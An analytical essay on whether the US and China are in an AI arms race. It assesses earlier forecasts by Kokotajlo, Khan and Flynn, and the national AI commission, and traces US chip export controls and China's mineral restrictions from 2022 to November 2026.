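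The game's starting positions only partly predicted which actors would matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that they concentrated on big firms, while much of the most innovative work came from start-ups. They had chosen Microsoft as a playable company mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. The game at first had no rule for computing power, and they added one when a participant asked. Players then fought over computing power in most games, but many of those games came after the American chip controls were in the news, so this is weak evidence of foresight.

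### A war novel without much AI

In *2034*, a novel by Elliot Ackerman, a former Marine, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral, China already has its advantage when the story begins. Chinese forces cut off the communications of a group of American destroyers in the South China Sea and sink the flagship. On the same day, an American pilot near Iran loses control of his F-35 fighter to enemies who steer it remotely. The war escalates to nuclear strikes on cities in both countries.

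In *2034*, China's superiority is in cyber warfare. Its forces can blind and silence American ships and hide their own. Ackerman and Stavridis don't explain in much detail how Chinese engineers managed this, and they don't make AI the cause. American forces are vulnerable because they depend on networks, so one remedy is to strip the modern electronics out of old planes. The sequel, *2054* (2024), deals with AI at length. *2034* is some evidence of American fears of Chinese technology in 2021, but it is a stretch to cite it as a scenario about an AI arms race.

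A closer match had appeared three years earlier in a journal published by the US National Defense University. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an article about AI in strategic decisions, opens with American and Chinese leaders authorising a limited nuclear exchange on 17 May 2024. The three officers used the scene to introduce their subject, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast.

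### The argument about race talk

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and either could make conflict more likely. The paper discusses what researchers can do about this and looks for other ways to describe the effort to build powerful AI that would encourage cooperation.

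In the precipice model, words alone could have this effect. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. If speeches about a life-or-death contest then raise enmity to 1, its safety falls to 0.3, although nobody's technology has changed. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, similarly argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems, rather than that the country would fall behind.

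Another objection was that the term "arms race" was inaccurate. Defense One (2018) pointed out that private companies were driving progress in AI and that much of the work was open and collaborative. It doubted that traditional arms control would work in this "so-called arms race", since there was little that governments could restrict. That was a fair description of 2018, when laboratories still published most of their methods, but it has become less accurate as they have grown more secretive.

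Belfield and Ruhl (2022) make the best historical case against race claims in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the Americans had about forty. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

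Their other example is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pushed for it feared that Germany would build one first, but in June 1942 German leaders had decided against an all-out effort. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to go ahead given what they knew, but wish the scientists had known more. They expect such mistakes to be easier to make with AI, because software is harder to inspect than missiles and an adversary can fake progress.

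Their article has a narrower aim than rejecting the term "arms race", though it is sometimes read that way. They call China and Russia real threats, accept that some sprints are justified, and ask for better intelligence before the next one. Both of their examples are false alarms, so the examples can't show how often such alarms are false. In July 2022 they dismissed the "frothier warnings" of an AI gap with China, because America and its allies dominated the chip supply chain, high-impact research and talent. That was a better reading of the evidence than Chaillan's claim nine months earlier that the race was over.

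The criticism of race talk has continued. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) collects essays from Cambridge against the idea of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing is powerful mainly because it can become self-fulfilling. This is plausible but difficult to test. If leaders talk about a race and a race follows, the talk may have caused it or may have been correct. The missile gap is a useful case because there was no gap, but the Americans believed in it and acted on it.

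The usual reply is that competition can be real whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accept this, saying that race rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, including China's announced goal of leading the world. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One", but it describes states and firms using many kinds of policy to keep their strategic advantage and deny it to competitors.

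A stronger version of the reply holds that American restraint would achieve nothing. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay sceptical of racing, reports that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, the American choice of words hardly matters. But their claim is about how Chinese leaders would behave, so it needs evidence from China rather than American statements about Chinese intentions.

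The name matters because it carries assumptions about what winning means, though the reply is right that a new one wouldn't end the competition. Lawfare notes that most readers take a race to have a finish line, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares AI with the space race that America won. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a "super weapon" that eclipses even nuclear arms, and on whether America and China are in a struggle for existence, as in the Second World War, or a long contest for advantage, as in the Cold War. Getting the atomic bomb first mattered a great deal in 1945, but it is less clear that coming second or third mattered as much afterwards.

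### What an arms race would look like

Business rivals also hurry, keep secrets and poach each other's staff, so the useful signs of an arms race between states are those that commercial competition alone wouldn't produce. An AI arms race between the United States and China should show five such signs, and the record since 2022 fits some of them much better than others.

1. Governments would run the leading projects or take control of the companies that do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, according to Belfield and Ruhl. Subsidies and military contracts for private companies are weaker signs, closer to the indirect races that were common in *Intelligence Rising*.
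2. Governments would impose secrecy. They would classify research, stop scientists from publishing or travelling, and hide the size of their projects. A company that merely keeps its methods from competitors is protecting its profits.
3. Developers would cut safety work for speed because of the foreign rival. If an American company shortens its tests because another American company is about to release a product, that fits the precipice model but says nothing about a race between states.
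4. Each government would refuse to sell the other the inputs it most needs, such as chips, manufacturing equipment and raw materials, and would accept the lost income. A government that sells its rival advanced chips for the revenue isn't acting as though its survival were at stake.
5. The two governments would not negotiate limits. This is the weakest of the five signs, because the United States and the Soviet Union held talks on nuclear weapons while they were still building them. Meetings between Washington and Beijing therefore prove little, whereas limits that both sides could verify and did keep would be strong evidence against an arms race.

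## Who foresaw the chip controls

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about a fight over chips between the United States and China fourteen months before the American controls of October 2022. Policy analysts had been calling for controls on chipmaking equipment since at least 2020. They were far more specific than Kokotajlo, though he is now better known for his foresight. Neither he nor the analysts described exactly what the government later did.

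### A passage under 2024

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021. In the part about 2024, he wrote that China and the United States "are in a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs". In his scenario, the battle wasn't slowing overall hardware progress much, partly because engineers were using AI to design chips. This reduced the talent and time needed and made it easier for newcomers to enter the industry, an effect he called small but growing.

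The scenario was right about the outcome, and "full-on chip battle" is a fair description of the situation by 2024. The United States had controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and a tariff on Chinese semiconductors, and in May it announced that it would double the tariff to 50%. China had restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

The date is more disputed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander counts the controls as a correct prediction with the wrong date, because they came "in late 2022, not mid-2024". But Kokotajlo never wrote "mid-2024". He described a battle under way at some point in 2024 and didn't say when it had started.

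Alexander's reading has some support. The parts of the story for 2022 and 2023 don't mention controls, so the word "now" suggests that something had changed. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) also told Kokotajlo that he had put the battle in 2024 instead of 2022, and Kokotajlo didn't object. But if the claim is scored for the date in the text, 2024, it was true. The strongest criticism of Kokotajlo is that a reader would have expected the escalation about a year later than it came.

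Alexander judges the passage strictly on its date but generously on its content. He reads it as a prediction that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, though Kokotajlo didn't say which goods the controls would cover, or even which country would impose them.

Chip designers outside China kept bringing out faster AI chips, so he was right that the battle would not hold back hardware progress overall. He was less accurate about what would drive that progress, and told Collier that he had probably overestimated both AI's effect on chip design and how fast companies could build new factories. In the story, the chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open, and a new shortage begins in 2026. In fact, nearly all the factories fell behind schedule and, as Collier points out, the shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory.

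A simpler explanation for the lack of a slowdown was available in 2021. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) estimated that Chinese firms had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, but only 3% after giving more weight to advanced chips. For chips close to the best available, the weighted share was 1.1%. Losing 1.1% of advanced production would have little effect on the world's progress, with or without AI chip designers. Easier chip design wouldn't have helped China much either, because its main difficulty was manufacturing.

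Kokotajlo said less about China's position than about the fight, but in the part about 2026 he wrote that chatbots built in China, in Russia and by the American right would be "generally less advanced" than those of the Western left. This implies that American companies would be ahead, and so far they have been. He did not say how large the gap would be or name any Chinese laboratory. Nothing in *What 2026 looks like* resembles DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025.

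Third countries are almost absent from the story, apart from Russia, which appears as a source of propaganda. Taiwan comes up once, when Chinese leaders are pleased with how AI propaganda is working in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and bring forward the date when they think they can safely annex Taiwan. Kokotajlo doesn't connect this with the chip battle, although Taiwan made most of the advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, whose cooperation the United States needed for any serious equipment controls, don't appear. A short story about AI can't cover everything, but a reader who wanted to know how a chip battle would work would have learned little from it.

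### What was public by August 2021

The chip battle had already begun when Kokotajlo wrote. Anyone who followed the trade press could have known the following:

- **January 2017.** A White House panel of semiconductor experts advised the government to work with allies on stricter export controls for semiconductors, as Electronic Design reported.
- **August 2018.** The United States put a 25% tariff on Chinese semiconductors.
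- **May 2019.** The US Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply any firm on that list.
- **2019.** Under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China.
- **May and August 2020.** The Commerce Department extended the Huawei rules to chips that foreign factories make with American tools. TSMC then stopped supplying the company.
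- **December 2020.** The department listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and said it would normally refuse licences for equipment that is needed only for the finest chips.
- **March 2021.** A commission set up by Congress recommended refusing advanced chipmaking equipment to the whole of China.

Read literally, "export controls and tariffs" described August 2021. Only "full-on" was new, meaning that the conflict would grow much bigger. Nordin (2023) describes how it grew. The Trump administration had acted erratically against individual Chinese companies, whereas the rules of October 2022 covered the entire semiconductor supply chain, including exports from allied countries. That was a real change, and a reader in 2021 could reasonably have expected the company-by-company approach to continue. The Atlantic Council's *US China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) notes that the Biden administration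 also kept adding bans on sales to particular Chinese firms.

By a rough calculation, the forecast deserves modest credit. Suppose a very good forecaster had a 90% chance of getting this prediction right, and an ordinary well-read person had a 60% chance. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds that the author is a very good forecaster by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a reader who started at even odds should move to 60%. Both rates are illustrative, but the second can't be much lower, given what the newspapers had been reporting.

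Kokotajlo's predictions about the technology were harder to make than his prediction of the chip battle. He wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about having them run longer before answering, which is roughly what happened. If a very good forecaster had a 30% chance of getting that right and an ordinary one 5%, his success raises the odds that he is a very good forecaster sixfold. A reader who started at even odds should move to about 86%. His reputation should rest on predictions like this one rather than on the chip battle.

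### Why Khan and Flynn wanted to control the machines

In April 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a proposal with the Brookings Institution. They wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, but they wanted democracies to keep selling the chips themselves to peaceful, commercial buyers in China.

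The argument starts from the cost of a new leading-edge chip factory, which was more than $10 billion. Equipment can account for up to 80% of the cost of building a factory. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, while Chinese companies made about 2% of the world's supply, much of it outdated. China was spending heavily on factories (SMIC received subsidies worth more than 40% of its revenue), but it was filling them with imported machines. If the three governments blocked exports of those machines, China could not use its money to catch up.

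Khan and Flynn gave two reasons to keep selling chips to China. First, Chinese companies that couldn't buy foreign chips would buy Chinese ones, even if they were worse, and those orders would pay for improvements at Chinese factories. Second, as long as China depended on imports, democracies could cut off particular buyers, such as military laboratories or surveillance agencies. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also aims to keep China dependent on imports of advanced chips.

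The proposal went well beyond EUV machines. Khan and Flynn's first priority was for the three countries to stop granting licences for any lithography equipment able to make chips with transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller. The countries already required these licences but usually granted them. Transistor size is the usual label for a generation of chips, and smaller sizes are newer. The limit was severe because 45-nanometre chips had been in mass production since 2007, and the most advanced chips in 2020 were at 5 nanometres. Khan and Flynn expected China's existing machines to wear out, after which its more advanced factories might have to close. They estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, and its quality-weighted share from 3% to 0.2%.

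They set the limit that low because of the older machines. Before EUV, chipmakers used deep ultraviolet immersion lithography, in which light passes through a film of water to give a sharper image. By exposing each layer several times, a factory can use an immersion machine to print much finer patterns than a single exposure allows, though this is slow and wastes more chips. Khan and Flynn thought that the Dutch refusal to supply EUV machines would keep Chinese factories from getting past 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future, and that only wider controls would push them back to less advanced chips.

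Later evidence supports Khan and Flynn's concern about immersion machines. CNAS (2025) calls the effort to deny China EUV machines remarkably successful, but reports that Chinese chipmakers have adapted immersion machines to make chips uncomfortably close to the cutting edge. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) calls the continued supply of immersion machines a critical gap in the 2022 controls. Both organisations want tighter rules, so they have a reason to stress the gap. Still, Khan and Flynn identified the problem more than two years before the government wrote those controls.

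They also argued that equipment makers would lose little in the long run, because the world's demand for chips doesn't depend on where the factories are. If Chinese factories couldn't buy machines, factories in Taiwan or South Korea would need more of them. ASML's chief executive said much the same about the EUV refusal, that machines the company couldn't ship to one country would go to another. This argument hasn't been properly tested, because the big equipment makers kept selling to China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, each of them more than doubled the share of its revenue from Chinese state-owned firms between 2022 and 2024.

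Khan and Flynn also thought that China had little prospect of building all the machines itself. They expected central planners to waste money, and they cited the shortage of experienced engineers, the complexity of the machines, and the established companies' long head start. By 2017, China's national chip fund had spent no more than $1 billion on equipment and materials. The prediction has held so far, though it was easier to make when China was spending so little. CNAS finds that China has since put years of expensive effort into EUV and still struggles to produce it at scale.

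The October 2022 rules adopted a weaker version of Khan and Flynn's proposal on chipmaking machines but went against their proposal on chips. The United States stopped selling its best AI chips to China, even to ordinary companies. CNAS (2023) describes this as a bet that weakening China's technology at once was worth more than keeping leverage for later. Keeping that leverage would have meant continuing to sell the chips, so that the United States could threaten to stop. Kokotajlo's vague phrase "export controls" covers both machines and chips, so he looks more accurate here than Khan and Flynn, who knew far more about the subject. But they were giving advice, and the government's decision not to follow it doesn't show that it was wrong.

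### The commission's warning

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was the vice-chair. The commission approved its report of about 750 pages in March 2021.

NSCAI's warning about China was conditional. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* said that China could become the world leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work called China an "AI peer in many areas" and the leader in some applications, and said they took its ambition to overtake the United States seriously. The headline of Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) made the warning sound more certain by changing "could lead" to "will dominate", although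 the article itself described only a risk.

NSCAI's *The Final Report* called for the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead" of its potential adversaries in chips. According to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, American regulators had long used their licensing powers to hold China's chip industry about two generations back, and the commission was asking the government to make the practice official.

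Leading factories reached 16 nanometres in 2014, 10 in 2016, 7 in 2018 and 5 in 2020, so a generation took about two years and a two-generation lead was roughly four years. The commission's method would have produced a larger lead. According to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, the commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to normally refuse licences for equipment able to make chips at 16 nanometres or below, including immersion machines. Without that equipment, China could have expanded production only at 22 nanometres and above, four generations behind the best chips of 2021. Because the threshold was fixed, the gap would also have grown each time TSMC moved to a smaller size. A four-generation lead is consistent with "at least two", but the policy was much more aggressive than that phrase suggests.

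America's lead also depended on factories in Taiwan. WestExec quotes Work as saying, when the report came out, that the United States was two generations ahead in advanced hardware but "110 miles away" from being perhaps two generations behind. He meant the distance between China and Taiwan, since China would gain the factories if it took the island. The commission therefore emphasized building factories at home. It proposed about $35 billion in grants and other funding and a 40% tax credit for chipmaking tools, and one of its officials told reporters that the best protection was to "run faster" than China.

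The commissioners warned that broadly separating the US and Chinese technology industries could deprive American universities and companies of scarce AI talent, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. They also asked the White House to look for areas in which the two countries could cooperate. Later writers who treat the report as a call for all-out technological war tend to omit the warning and the request.

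### Forecast, cause or prevention

Kokotajlo had to guess what Washington would do, while Khan, Flynn and the commission were trying to influence it. Some of these advisers soon had the power to act on their own advice. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and sat on the commission, joined the White House staff in March 2021 to work on technology and national security, and Khan later worked on the same subject at the National Security Council. Their ideas very likely had some effect on the controls.

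But this influence is easy to exaggerate. If the commission's report had been the main cause of the controls, the government would presumably have adopted its most detailed recommendation, which was to deny immersion machines to all of China. According to the House committee, the eventual ban applied only to particular Chinese companies. The ban on ordinary sales of AI chips also went against Khan and Flynn's advice. Officials were evidently choosing among ideas for reasons of their own. The subsidies fit the commission's advice better. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave grants and tax breaks for American chip factories. But President Biden had promised to support $37 billion in similar measures shortly before the report came out.

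If China still trails in 2031, a defender of the report could argue that the United States prevented a Chinese lead by heeding the commission's warning. That argument holds only if the government acted early enough and on a large enough scale.

In the first two years after the report, America's lead in language models clearly didn't depend on the subsidies or the chip controls. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the month Congress passed the subsidies and two months before the chip controls. American companies had built their lead with private money and chips from Taiwan while the government was still debating the report. The "current trends" in language models therefore favoured America when the commissioners wrote, and the commissioners seem to have misread them. Few people in early 2021 thought that chatbots would matter so much.

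The warning is untested for the later part of the decade, because in October 2022 the United States began to act on a scale that could plausibly affect who leads in 2031.

The commissioners feared a China that no longer needed American technology, and acting on their warning could bring that about. If Khan and Flynn were right about why China should be able to buy foreign chips, then refusing to sell them gives every Chinese AI company a reason to order from Huawei and SMIC, and those orders pay for better Chinese factories. Three months after the controls began, CNAS similarly predicted that they would work in the short term but that American control over key technologies would weaken with time. How soon that happens depends largely on whether SMIC can get the equipment to fill Chinese orders.

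## The chip controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The US government tightened its controls on chips for China in 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time closing gaps in the earlier rules. In 2025 and 2026 it changed direction several times. It stopped sales of one chip and then allowed them again for a share of the revenue, approved a much better chip, and finally restricted the renting of chips in other countries. China turned down many of the chips that Washington offered and limited exports of minerals that American industry needs.

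### How American rules reach chips made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. It lists products by their technical properties, and a company must apply for a licence to send a listed product to a listed country. BIS announces how it will treat applications. Officials refuse nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial" and consider each one on its merits under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore open a market by changing the review policy, even if the product stays on the list.

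The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if they never enter the United States, because TSMC uses American machines and software. BIS made the same claim over Huawei's chips in 2020. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended it to advanced chips for all of China.

### The thresholds of October 2022

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions at once.

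1. **Interconnect speed.** The chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting its memory. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so slow links waste much of the chips' power.
2. **Performance.** The number of operations the chip could do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to at least 4,800. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so without the multiplication a chip's score would depend on which format its maker quoted.

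BIS applied a presumption of denial to these chips. It argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its stated grounds were mainly military.

The same rule restricted chipmaking. Suppliers needed a licence to send equipment to Chinese factories making advanced memory, or processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. American citizens needed a licence to help such factories, even with foreign equipment. Factories in China owned by American or allied companies could get case-by-case review.

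Companies complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given them no time to prepare. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. That fear was reasonable, since buyers stockpiled memory before later controls.

### Performance density, October 2023

The interconnect condition had an obvious weakness, since a company could slow a powerful chip's links to below 600 gigabytes a second and sell it freely. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with links of 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800, a similar version of the newer H100.

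In October 2023, BIS kept the performance measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), but dropped the interconnect condition. Performance density replaced it, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Without this second measure, a company could have split a powerful processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and wired them back together.

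For chips meant for data centres, the new limits were:

| TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Licence needed |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Restricted if density is 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Restricted if density is 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | Free |

In the two middle rows, a chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a full licence. For a chip below that density, the seller could notify the government first and might then be allowed to ship it.

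BIS also tried to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through other countries. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries and said it would generally approve sales there. But it would normally refuse a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, wherever the chips were going.

### The A100, H800 and H20

Nvidia publishes the specifications needed to test its chips against both rules. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result (624 × 8 = 4,992). Its silicon covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0.

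| Chip | TPP | Links, GB/s | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 19 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The A100 only just met both conditions of the first rule, so BIS probably set the thresholds with that chip in mind. The H800 had more than three times the A100's performance, but Chinese companies could buy it for about seven months in 2023 because its links were too slow to meet the first rule's conditions. The second rule easily covered the H800.

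Nvidia designed the H20 after the second rule, and the rule's limits explain the chip's unusual specifications. To be sold freely, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 must have a density below 3.2, so it needs more than 750 square millimetres of silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or above must have a density below 1.6, so it needs more than 1,500 square millimetres. A lithography machine can't print a single piece of silicon larger than about 858 square millimetres. The most powerful single-piece chip that Nvidia could sell freely would therefore have a TPP just under 2,400 and an area between 750 and 858 square millimetres. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres.

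Two smaller chips that Nvidia prepared for China at the same time also each fell just below a limit. The L20's density was about 3.14, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2's TPP was 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

The H20 has only about 15% of the H800's processing performance, which makes it poor for training large models, but it is much better for running them. To write each word or piece of a word, a chip must read the whole model from memory, and the 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read it 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so the H20 can answer a single user faster. The H100 has the advantage when serving many users at once, because it can use each reading of the model for all of them.

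Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned chips to get around a limit, she would restrict the new ones the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until sixteen months after her warning.

### Memory and equipment, December 2024

In December 2024 BIS tightened its controls on the parts and machines that China needed to make its own AI chips. It added eight entries to its control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These entries covered high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

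For memory, BIS again based the limit on density, restricting any stack of high-bandwidth memory that could move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second and covers a little over 100 square millimetres, so its density is around 7. Every stack then in production exceeded the limit. But the limit applied only to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still send China the fast memory already mounted inside an H20.

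The equipment measures applied more widely abroad. For some Chinese factories, BIS claimed authority over foreign machines that contained even one chip made with American technology. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, so the measures did little to restrict the Dutch immersion lithography machines that Khan and Flynn had wanted to stop in 2020.

The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls on Chinese companies that designed their own chips and had foreign foundries make them. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required a foundry to assume that any processor at 16 or 14 nanometres or below was a restricted AI chip. The foundry could drop that assumption if BIS trusted the designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than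 30 billion transistors, compared with 54 billion in the A100.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Up to this point, policy had moved in the direction that the older scenarios led readers to expect. *What 2026 looks like* has a "full-on chip battle" by 2024 and neither government eases off afterwards. The congressional commission of 2021 wanted to make denial of chipmaking equipment a standing policy. The record after January 2025 is much less steady:

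| Date | American step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Stops enforcing the January "diffusion rule", which set licence terms for AI chips worldwide | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales for a share of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends the Entity List to companies that listed firms own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends that extension for a year | Looser |
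| January 2026 | Opens the way to H200 sales | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting of chips abroad | Tighter |

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or interconnect speeds. This closed the gap in the 2023 rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

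The payment was legally questionable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that the government had not yet put the arrangement into a regulation.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. The H200 still needed a licence, but the bureau would now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

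The H200 scores about 15,800 and 4,800 on these measures. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is just inside the limit, and Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far outside it. Officials seem to have written this rule to fit particular chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the rule then in force.

The exporter had to promise several things:

- The sale would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
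- China would receive no more than half as many units of the product as American customers had.
- The Chinese buyer would screen anyone who used the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States would test samples from each shipment.

The last condition meant that chips from Taiwan had to pass through the United States on their way to China. The government had just put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, so it could collect its share as an import duty and avoid an export tax.

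BIS justified the decision as a way to keep America's lead in AI, and its conditions did protect American buyers. But the chip was more than three times as powerful as the one BIS had called a military danger in 2022. A government that expected an imminent contest for survival would probably not accept a quarter of the price as compensation. The decision is easier to explain if officials saw AI chips partly as a commercial product and partly as something to bargain with.

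Beijing largely declined the offer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied existed. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and they treated the H200 similarly. In July 2026 a US official described shipments as "minimal". By December, according to the Hindustan Times, China had effectively blocked imports of the H200 to push companies towards Chinese chips.

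The newspaper also reports claims that a large number of H200s are in Hong Kong. These are hard to reconcile with the official's statement, since American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020. Either shipments grew after July, some of the chips arrived without a licence, or the stockpile is smaller than claimed.

Khan and Flynn's plan to keep China dependent on foreign chips could work only if Chinese companies were free to buy them. By 2026, the Chinese government was turning those chips away.

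### China's controls on minerals

China answered the chip rules with export licence rules of its own. It produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, used in radio and power chips, and most of the world's germanium, used in fibre optics and night vision. In July 2023 it announced that exporters of both metals would need licences. It extended the requirement to graphite in October 2023, three days after the second American chip rule, and to antimony, which is used in ammunition, in 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after the American measures on memory and equipment, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

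China's strongest measures concerned rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them and magnets containing them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week in May. China introduced the licences in response to Trump's tariffs rather than a chip rule, so they are only indirect evidence about the chip dispute.

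The events of that autumn are better evidence. On 29 September 2025 BIS began to apply its Entity List automatically to any company at least 50% owned by firms on the list. Ten days later, China extended its licence requirement to five more rare earths and to foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It promised to review applications case by case if the buyer made processors at 14 nanometres or below. China was now claiming authority over goods made abroad, as the United States had done with chips made in Taiwan.

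After Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of October, both governments eased some of their restrictions. China suspended its October measures for a year and later suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its ownership rule for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) connects that suspension with the trade negotiations.

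China's threat to restrict rare earth exports therefore very probably changed at least one American export rule. It is less clear that the threat helped China get access to Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, because Nvidia was also lobbying hard for those sales and the US government wanted the money from them.

### The rental rule of November 2026

By 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in a foreign data centre. BIS restricted such rentals in a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which it released in mid-November 2026 and which took effect on 19 November.

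It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed this threshold, as are five of Nvidia's large racks, which each hold 72 newer chips.

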